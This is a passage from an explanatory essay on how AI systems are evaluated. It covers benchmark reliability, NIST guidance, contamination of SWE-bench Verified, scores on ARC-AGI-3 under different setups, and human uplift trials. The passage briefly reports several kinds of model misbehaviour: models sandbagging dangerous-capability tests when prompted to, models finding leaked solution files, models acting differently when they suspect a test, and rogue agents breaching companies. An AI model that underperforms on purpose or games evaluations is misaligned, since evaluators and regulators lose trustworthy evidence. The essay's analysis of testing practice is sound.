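Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. Those models are now at least a year old, and the researchers call their findings preliminary, but the distinction between accuracy and reliability does not depend on the models. Suppose two assistants each answer 70% of the office's questions correctly. One always fails on the same 60 questions, and the other fails on a different 60 each time. The office could send the first assistant's 60 questions to a caseworker,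 but it could not do this with the second assistant, even though both are equally accurate.

They also found that errors in a benchmark distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, a system that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. When they removed known grading errors from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. An evaluator who followed their advice would therefore need to check the answer key more carefully than one who reported only accuracy.

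The Princeton group wants evaluators to run each task several times (it uses five runs), vary the wording and conditions, and publish transcripts. A machine can do all of this, so the criticism isn't a call for studies with people. But the group also asks evaluators to state whether a system will work alone or under a person's supervision, since 90% accuracy might be enough with supervision but not without it. A benchmark can't show whether that supervision works, as the trial with caseworkers illustrates.

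In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups focus on the first group of practices. They argue that the choice of what to measure has the highest stakes, because an evaluation can follow every later practice and still miss the harm that matters most. NFHA had tried out the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers. Such a model could steer buyers of different races to different neighborhoods, and no accuracy score would reveal this if every recommended house met the buyer's stated needs.

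The groups ask NIST to include tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact in high-stakes fields. A test for disparate treatment might submit the same request twice, changing only a detail that suggests the buyer's race. Disparate impact means results differ between demographic groups even though the system treats identical requests alike. An automated benchmark could cover much of both, and the groups want NIST to support more benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and similar fields.

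They also want human review and field testing in those fields, and their own trial run gives a practical reason. NFHA scored its results automatically, but only a manual check of the raw data revealed invented content and faults in the prompt templates. It also found that the procedure would break if the provider withdrew the AI model that did the scoring, a risk for any specification that relies on a commercial model as judge.

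In the letter, the groups ask NIST to "require" certain tests and to make others mandatory. AI 800-2, however, is voluntary guidance. It could recommend a test for steering, but a housing agency or a court would have to make that test binding.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of the same kind that the test might have contained.

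Let pᵢ be the probability that the assistant answers question i correctly on any one try. Then

benchmark accuracy = (1/n) × (sum of pᵢ over the n questions in the test)

generalized accuracy = the average of p over the whole class of similar questions.

The plain average of the scores estimates both, but with different uncertainty. Call the average variance between tries at the same question W, which is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Questions also differ in difficulty. Call the variance of pᵢ between questions B. With k tries per question, the standard errors are approximately

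benchmark accuracy: √(W / nk)

generalized accuracy: √((B + W/k) / n).

Suppose the office's assistant always gets 150 of the 200 questions right, gets each of another 40 right half the time, and always gets the other 10 wrong. Its accuracy is 85%, W is 0.05 and B is 0.0775.

| Tries per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
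| 5 | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 points |

Running a model more times on these 200 questions eventually removes all uncertainty about its accuracy on them, but little of the uncertainty about its accuracy on the questions applicants will ask next month. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work for practitioners, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If an agency buys the higher-scoring of two such models, that model may have scored higher only because the benchmark happened to include questions that suited it.

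Keller and colleagues also use the generalized linear mixed models mentioned earlier. This method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form it assumes

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question,

where the easiness values follow a bell curve. If the assumption holds, results from many models help to pin down how hard each question is, which narrows the uncertainty about every model's generalized accuracy. The cost is the extra assumption, though evaluators can partly check it against the data.

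The results for the 22 models on three widely used benchmarks also showed patterns that an average would hide. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, a group of models averaged about 83%. On the task about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about logical fallacies, they answered each question less consistently, and their results varied less between questions. This difference is close to the Princeton group's distinction between a system with known weak spots and one that fails unpredictably, and it can be measured from the same data with no extra work beyond repeated tries.

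Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the test. If the office's test questions are all clear and complete, the 85% applies to other clear and complete questions, but not to questions from applicants who leave out half the facts. The calculation also treats the test questions as a random sample, while most benchmark makers collect whatever questions they can get. Evaluators can use AI 800-3 to state the uncertainty from sampling, but not to determine whether they sampled from the right class of questions.

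### International guidance and its exclusions

The Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and addresses third-party evaluators, who test models they did not make. It assumes they will use existing tests, and it does not cover building new ones, red-teaming, testing AI agents, testing how a model tends to behave, or human uplift studies. For uplift studies, it refers readers to suggestions by the research institute RAND. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which is the part officials most need, since they rarely run tests themselves but often have to decide what a score means.

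The Network advises evaluators who adjust prompts to improve a model's performance to do so on different questions from those they report. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. On the office's 200-question benchmark, that would leave about 50 questions for the final score. At 85% accuracy, the standard error for one run would be 5 points, twice what it is with all 200. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning items matters more. With a test this small, the office might do better to tune on 40 questions and keep 160 for the final score.

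The guidance also covers ways a score can mislead even when the scoring works as designed. A model may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. It may also behave differently because something in the question suggests that it is being tested. The Network recommends closing off internet access where the task does not need it and reading transcripts, particularly of odd or failed runs. Where an AI model does the grading, the Network recommends comparing its grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

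### Tests that governments run

NIST has tested technology of this kind since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced its newest program, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on July 27, 2026. Researchers contribute original datasets and tasks, and developers submit models. NIST returns to an earlier practice by running the models on data that the developers never see.

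The program starts with models that handle both images and text, in three fields: quantum science, genomics, and video for public safety. Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warns that results on so few datasets should not be assumed to predict performance in all real-world uses, and that publishing a score does not mean the government endorses the product. AITE addresses contaminated test data, but its tests do not involve people using the system. As with any secret test, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the items, though NIST has no AI product to sell.

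Other official tests are less transparent. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics, or when companies would start using the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers hacking capabilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Keeping the items of a hacking test secret is easy to justify, but if the metrics are also secret, nobody outside can tell what a good result would mean, and the test loses most of what made benchmarks attractive to public bodies.

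Governments also commission tests from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published in October through a partnership with NIST's center, now called CAISSI. DualChem should help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

### ARIA, a government test with people in it

NIST's pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) took a different approach. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to evaluate systems this complex. He said human testers can reveal effects that nobody knew about in advance.

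Five organizations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals, and planning trips. Each scenario stood in for a more serious risk. A spoiler represented private or dangerous information, an allergen in a recipe represented failures of personalization such as harmful bias, and an invented landmark represented confident falsehoods. An application could fail by releasing what it should withhold or by withholding what it should release, so a television chatbot could not pass by refusing to discuss the series.

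NIST tested the applications with pre-defined prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users. The ordinary users first chatted about any topic they liked. Then they did a task such as planning a meal or a trip, sending as many messages as they wanted and stopping when they felt they had what they needed. Afterward they rated the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate, and answered questions about trust and whether they would cook the meal. Annotators separately labeled the 508 conversations.

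A "measurement tree" then combined these answers into one risk score between 0 and 10. NIST published examples for three applications:

| Type of test | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-defined prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Combined score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, since each did a different task, but the columns do show how the tree works. In each one, the combined score is the highest of the three scores above it. This cautious rule makes sense if any one kind of failure is enough to cause harm. It also means that the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a script of eight prompts. The combined score would have been the same if its ordinary users had been twice as unhappy. The average of the three scores would have been 4.2. The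 combined score alone doesn't show that people had no influence on it.

Another difficulty is that annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in the other 111 cases (15%). NIST also reports a calibrated set of labels for the same question, with 49 yes and 218 no. Among the clear answers, the share of violations is 29% in the first set and 18% in the calibrated set. Some other categories have very few labels, such as the one on how the conversations went, which has 62 labels from two annotators. NIST decided which questions should count toward the combined score only after the testing, and it suggests that future evaluations could decide this at the design stage.

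ARIA's plans had been larger than its pilot. A summary by the consultancy ML Strategies describes field tests with hundreds or thousands of people, under test or control conditions. Under the pilot's instructions, every field tester received an application, so the results can show how people experienced a trip planner but not whether anyone planned a better trip with it than without it.

NIST never meant ARIA to certify products, and it does not set thresholds in its evaluation programs or recommend one technique as the best for a purpose. Its later work helps others plan their own evaluations. NIST lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated September 18, 2026, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, gives organizations a four-stage method for building an assessment around their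 own objectives. The welfare office could use either to plan a test with applicants. Because each test would be fitted to its setting, two offices might end up with quite different tests, and their results would then be difficult to compare.

Guidance on measuring effects on people has only just begun to appear. In January, CAISI said it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation. On November 24, it opened comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST's website now uses for much of what it used to call AI. Comments are due by February 22, more than a year after the draft on automated benchmarks came out.

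## How companies use benchmark scores, and the limits they know of

Companies have to build, buy and release models while NIST is still writing that guidance. They use benchmark scores for four purposes: steering a model's development, announcing the model, deciding whether to release it, and choosing a supplier. A score that is good enough for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

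### Four uses of a score

Suppose the company behind the welfare office's assistant rewrites the assistant's instructions and wants to know whether this helped. The old version answers 170 of the 200 questions correctly and the new one 174. If the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, the difference of 2 points would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. But they answered the same questions. If the new version gained eight questions and lost four, the standard error is only about

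√(8 + 4) / 200 = 1.7 points.

The improvement could still be due to chance, but if the new version had lost 12 correct answers and gained only two, the company would have good reason to undo the change. To guide development, a company needs a test that is quick, sensitive to small changes and the same every time, and it hardly matters whether 87% is good in any absolute sense.

An announcement invites comparison with other companies' models, so its scores should come from the same test conditions those models faced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, opens with several results, including 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. A company that wants a good headline has an incentive to try many configurations and report the best result. It may also spend heavily on computing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*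 cites an estimate that OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to score well on an earlier ARC-AGI test.

A buyer needs to know how well a model will do the buyer's own work, and at what price. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on its combined index at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's list price per token (tokens are the word fragments that providers charge for) is 20% of Astra's, so a buyer with only the price list would have underestimated the saving. The index doesn't measure how accurately each model answers questions about the rules on medical deductions, so the welfare office would have to test that with its own 200 questions.

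To decide whether to release a model, a company has to compare its score with a fixed standard, not just with the score of last year's model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, lists separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" levels of biological capability. On tests of dangerous capabilities, as on the light-weight tests in the EU's Code of Practice, a low score favors the developer, so the company needs evidence that the model could not have done better. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, researchers in 2024 prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. A developer could do the same to avoid regulation, a practice known as sandbagging.

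### What people in these jobs report

*More than Marketing?*, which appeared in December 2024, is the larger of two interview studies on this subject. A team led from Stanford University interviewed 19 people in the United States: eight in product work, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A higher score often decided the comparison in research but rarely did in product and policy work, where a bad score counted for more than a good one.

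One research engineer described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist at a product company recalled late nights looking for a better version of a model after its scores dropped shortly before release. But a software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

These accounts don't quite agree, and the study offers no way to tell which is typical. The researchers sorted 521 interview passages under 85 codes, and the code for deciding whether to use a model based on benchmark results has three entries. Their finding that low scores prevent deployment more often than high scores lead to it therefore reflects what people remembered rather than a count of decisions.

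Interviewees explained why a good score left them unsure. One asked what to make of models that score 70 to 80% on a legal benchmark, which might be far too low for use with clients, or excellent if lawyers score 60%. Another compared a benchmark to a bathroom scale, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but doesn't help much in telling which of two people is healthier. Many had built in-house tests closer to their own use, and some of these were kept private so that AI companies could not train on them. One company's chief technology officer had given up automated tests altogether because the improvements that mattered were too subtle for a program to score.

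The researchers explain this mixture of use and doubt with a theory of how people come to accept new technology at work. The theory has four conditions: people expect the tool to help them do their job, it takes little effort to use, people whose opinions matter to them think they should use it, and the necessary infrastructure exists. Benchmarks met the last three, since they were easy to run, they usually came with code, and, as one doctoral student put it, everyone uses them. But product and policy staff doubted that benchmarks would help them do their jobs.

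Full specification helps with two of these conditions, since a test that is completely written down takes less effort to use and can come with its own software. The theory fits less well in treating expected usefulness as the most important condition, because people who doubted the tests' usefulness ran them anyway. The four uses explain much of this mismatch, since an engineer can find a benchmark very helpful for comparing two versions of a model and still refuse to rely on it when deciding whether to release either one.

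For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces things like toxic language or harmful advice. Four worked in industry at the time. The developers often did not know whether anyone used their tests. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other companies had adopted it. That developer had meant to keep improving the test but stopped for lack of feedback. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, and that person estimated an expiration date for each dataset.

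The industry developers relied on red-teaming, usage logs, and user feedback to make decisions at their own companies. They contrasted these continually adaptable methods with the fixed tests published in journals. Disagreement about what counts as harmful, even among experts, was another difficulty.

Five interviews can show that some developers work this way, but not how many do. Even if a random sample of five had all given the same answer, the true share of developers who would give it could be as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence. The sample wasn't random, since Li and colleagues found the five mainly through their own professional contacts and social media. A developer who gets no feedback also can't tell whether nobody uses a test or many companies run it without mentioning it.

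### The range of defects

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by researchers at the European Commission, covers about 100 critical studies from 2014 through 2024 and sorts the problems into nine classes. Some are in the test itself: careless or undocumented data, weak construct validity, and a narrow range dominated by English text. Others come from how people make and use tests, including commercial pressure, gaming, neglect of the setting where a system will operate, and trust in a benchmark merely because others cite it. The remaining two are that models outgrow tests and that nobody can write a test for a risk they haven't thought of. Because the review includes only work that set out to criticize benchmarks, it is a poor guide to how often these problems occur, though a good one to what can go wrong.

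The review complicates the explanation of why benchmarks spread, because it shows that many test makers have not written down their automated tests completely, although they could. Of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, only four came with scripts for replicating their results, and no more than ten included repeated evaluation runs or reported statistical significance.

Weak construct validity often comes from a shortcut that the test makers did not notice. In one case from the review, a model identified collapsed lungs on X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of these images also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to rely on the tube. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The high score was genuine, but it did not show how well the model could find untreated patients, which is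 what a hospital needs.

A test can also measure a real skill that is only a small part of the job. Passing the bar exam takes legal knowledge, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. One study in the review found that results on many safety tests rise and fall with a model's general ability, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

### Leaked answers and a low ceiling

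When test items leak into training data, the effect on the score is easy to work out. If a model would answer a share a of unseen items correctly, has seen a share L of the items in training, and gets a share m of those right, then

score = (1 − L)a + Lm.

If a model has already seen 30% of a test's problems, and solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest, it scores about 70%. It will outrank a better model that has seen none of the test and solves 65% of it. In 2023, two researchers tested GPT-4 on the easiest category of programming-contest problems. It regularly solved problems added to the contest site before September 5, 2021, but none of those added later.

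Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the leading models get nearly everything right. The remaining differences between them are then small compared with chance variation and errors in the test. The highest score a model can reliably reach can be well below 100% if the test marks correct answers to some items as wrong.

SWE-bench Verified had both problems. Its 500 programming tasks come from 12 open-source projects. The model sees a bug report and the code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and companies soon reported scores on it with almost every major model. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

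Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore had engineers examine 138 tasks that its older o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a valid fix that used any other name failed. Another task's tests checked for three faults when the bug report described only one.

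About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. A model that worked only from the bug reports could therefore score no more than about 84%, apart from lucky guesses, and the record score was already within about 3 points of that.

A model that has memorized the original fix can exceed this ceiling, because it can reproduce what the tests check for. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the record score had risen by about that much in six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but on one task the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's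 later release notes.

OpenAI has an interest in which coding tests its rivals use, but its evidence against SWE-bench Verified is still convincing, partly because OpenAI made that test and included its own model among those affected by contamination. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which it calls imperfect but less contaminated. The research group Epoch AI has reached a similar view, and its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks and substantially upgraded its test setup in February 2026, so scores with the same name may not come from the same test.

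### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup alone can change a score. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people who played the same games. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, calibrated it with about 500 members of the public.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's standard setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to figure out the game again at each move, using only a list of past moves and its own short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also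 dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced old material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI put the average human tester's score at 48%.

ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores use one standard approach without provider-specific settings so that the comparison is fair. It then began to test models both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

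| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort level can shift the score by up to 45 points on the standard setup, but by about 3 on the adapted one. Checking these figures would be expensive, since each run cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

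GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the model was the first to reach 100%, and that users had complained about its faults. That score presumably comes from the adapted setup, on which GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9%. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the standard setup was only 62.7%, so the same games can be saturated on one setup and still useful on the other.

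Readers can easily mix up the two series. ARC Prize's *Results* table gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and doesn't mention the setup. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The gain on the standard setup was 55 points, which is still remarkable, and the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain come from the change of setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar point about the launch, though it noted that ARC Prize had published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores the same day.

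ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one to find out what a model can do with the tools its provider built for it. The adapted score should matter more to buyers who will use those tools, and to anyone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because an attacker is unlikely to turn off the model's memory. A common interface is appealing for comparing providers, but it can put a model at a disadvantage if its makers trained it to rely on its earlier reasoning. A company that announces only one of the two scores should at least say which one it is.

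### What a flawed test can still do

Companies that know these limits still have good reasons to run benchmarks. The first is that many faults cancel out when a developer compares two versions of the same model. If 16% of the tasks are impossible, they are impossible for both versions. Even a saturated test, which can no longer rank the best models, is useful here, because a fall from 98% to 90% is a clear sign that something broke. The exception is a new version trained on leaked answers, since memorized answers could hide a loss of skill.

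Screening works for a different reason. Suppose 100 assistants are on the market, and 40 of them would serve the county's applicants well. A rough test passes 95% of the good ones, but also 40% of the rest:

| | Good assistants | Poor assistants | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 38 | 24 | 61% |
| Fail | 2 | 36 | 5% |

A pass is weak evidence that an assistant is good, since more than a third of those that pass are poor, but a failure is almost decisive evidence that it is poor. The office could drop the 38 candidates that fail in an afternoon, lose only two good ones, and spend its caseworkers' time on the rest. This difference may also explain why low scores had more influence than high ones in *More than Marketing?*. The study mentions a parallel in environmental protection, where scientists use pollutant benchmarks to set aside cases of negligible concern and pick out others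 for investigation, but not to make the final decision.

The argument holds only if good systems rarely fail, and a poor setup can make them fail more often. If the setup let only 60% of the good assistants pass, 16 of the 52 rejected assistants would be good ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would have been a bad reason to reject it for a long task in which it could keep its reasoning. Before ruling a system out, an evaluator should read some of the failed attempts and check that the system had the memory, tools and time it would have in use.

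Companies need the same care before they treat a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities as grounds for releasing a model. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory biology would probably be of little help to a novice, provided that neither its setup nor its developer held it back. A high score does not prove that the model would be of much help, because it only shows knowledge.

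Interviewees in all three of the Stanford team's groups also wanted people to examine the models that remained after screening, but many said the expense deterred them. OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own tests. In its post on SWE-bench Verified, it cites GDPval, an evaluation in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

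## Measuring what AI does to people's performance

The welfare office can't learn from trained reviewers' grades how many more applicants would hand in a correct form if they had the assistant. That would require comparing the same applicants with and without the assistant, which nobody can do directly.

### One person, two possible results

Take a single applicant, i. Let Yᵢ(1) be her result if she has the assistant, and Yᵢ(0) her result if she has only the printed guide and the telephone line. A correct form counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. The effect of the assistant on her is

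effectᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

An office can see how someone first fills in a form with an AI assistant or without one, but not both. If they used the assistant and got the form right, they might also have got it right without it. Asking them to fill in the form again without help wouldn't show whether the assistant made the difference, because they learned something the first time.

The office therefore has to compare groups. If it compares people who chose the assistant with people who did not, it gets

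users' average − non-users' average = average effect on users + (users' average if they had lacked the assistant − non-users' average).

In the earlier example, 60% of the assistant's users and 50% of non-users handed in correct forms. If 57% of the users would have done so with the usual help, the assistant added 3 percentage points, and the other 7 came from existing differences between the people who chose to use it and those who didn't. Random assignment makes such differences zero on average, so the gap between the groups estimates the assistant's effect.

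An average effect doesn't show how many people the assistant helped and how many it harmed. A gain of 10 points could mean that the assistant helped 10 applicants in every 100 and harmed nobody, or that it helped 25 and misled 15 who would otherwise have got the form right.

The effect also depends on the circumstances. An applicant may gain a lot on the questions about medical costs and nothing on the ones about her address. Suggestions beside each field may help her more than a chat window she has to open. New model versions and practice both change Y(1). Y(0) can also change over time, because once search engines use AI to answer questions about benefits, the "usual help" includes some of what the trial is testing.

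### A laboratory trial with novices

The Active Site trial is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 people to use language models plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The five tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

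The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks. They chose the number of participants based on assumed success rates, and they had also asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for predictions.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points |
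| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 points |

How far off the forecasters were depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. They expected the models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes their forecast but also a drop to about a quarter of the rate. The trial estimates the difference in percentage points much more precisely. An approximate calculation from the counts puts it between 10 points worse and 7 points better, which excludes the forecast gain of 15. Because so few people in either group finished, even a doubling of the success rate would have produced only a few extra successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have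 raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

The results on individual tasks look somewhat better for the models, with higher success rates on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, but this just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. That comparison deserves less weight, though, because it drops 25 people after random assignment.

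The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are somewhat similar, so data from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. With this model, they estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, and a threefold one is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled results.

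They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, because a person who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. A statistical model that treats progress as an ordered scale handles this better. It gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further.

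Benchmarks had suggested that the models would help much more. METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models the participants could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them grew more confident that the models would have helped.

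### Developers who felt faster

In METR's trial, software developers who had used AI overestimated how much it helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the design. Developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, allowing it on 136 tasks and forbidding it on 110. Each developer worked under both conditions but never repeated a task, because having already solved it would affect the second attempt.

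METR measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

and estimated S at +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means about 119 minutes with it. Developers had predicted 76 minutes. When METR asked them after the study, their estimates implied 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted 61 and 62.

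The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, which is harder to judge because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

The developers' forecasts, made before the random draw, also helped correct the estimate. In the raw data, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, as the forecasts had indicated. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 19%.

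Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait, and check the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size, which averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. Neither of these two factors applies to someone starting a small program from scratch.

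METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (95% interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

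Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would cut seven of them to 95 minutes and the other three to 40, for an average saving of 21.5%. If the developer is unwilling to do those three without AI and keeps them out of the study, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. Even with perfect random assignment, that figure is wrong for the developer's work as a whole. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the true speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, raises the overall speedup from 6% to 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a large effect.

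Time had also become hard to record, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and it was unclear which minutes belonged to which task. METR is considering several new designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI, but those tasks would no longer be their own work. Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI would also prevent this, but it would drive away more of AI's keenest users and make the estimate less precise. In May, METR (2026) ran a survey instead. METR acknowledges that the main weakness of surveys is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, as the developers in its first trial had shown.

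### Code written and software released

The METR trials measured time per task. In the first trial, developers took longer when they could use AI but produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, so counting lines of code instead would have led to the opposite conclusion.

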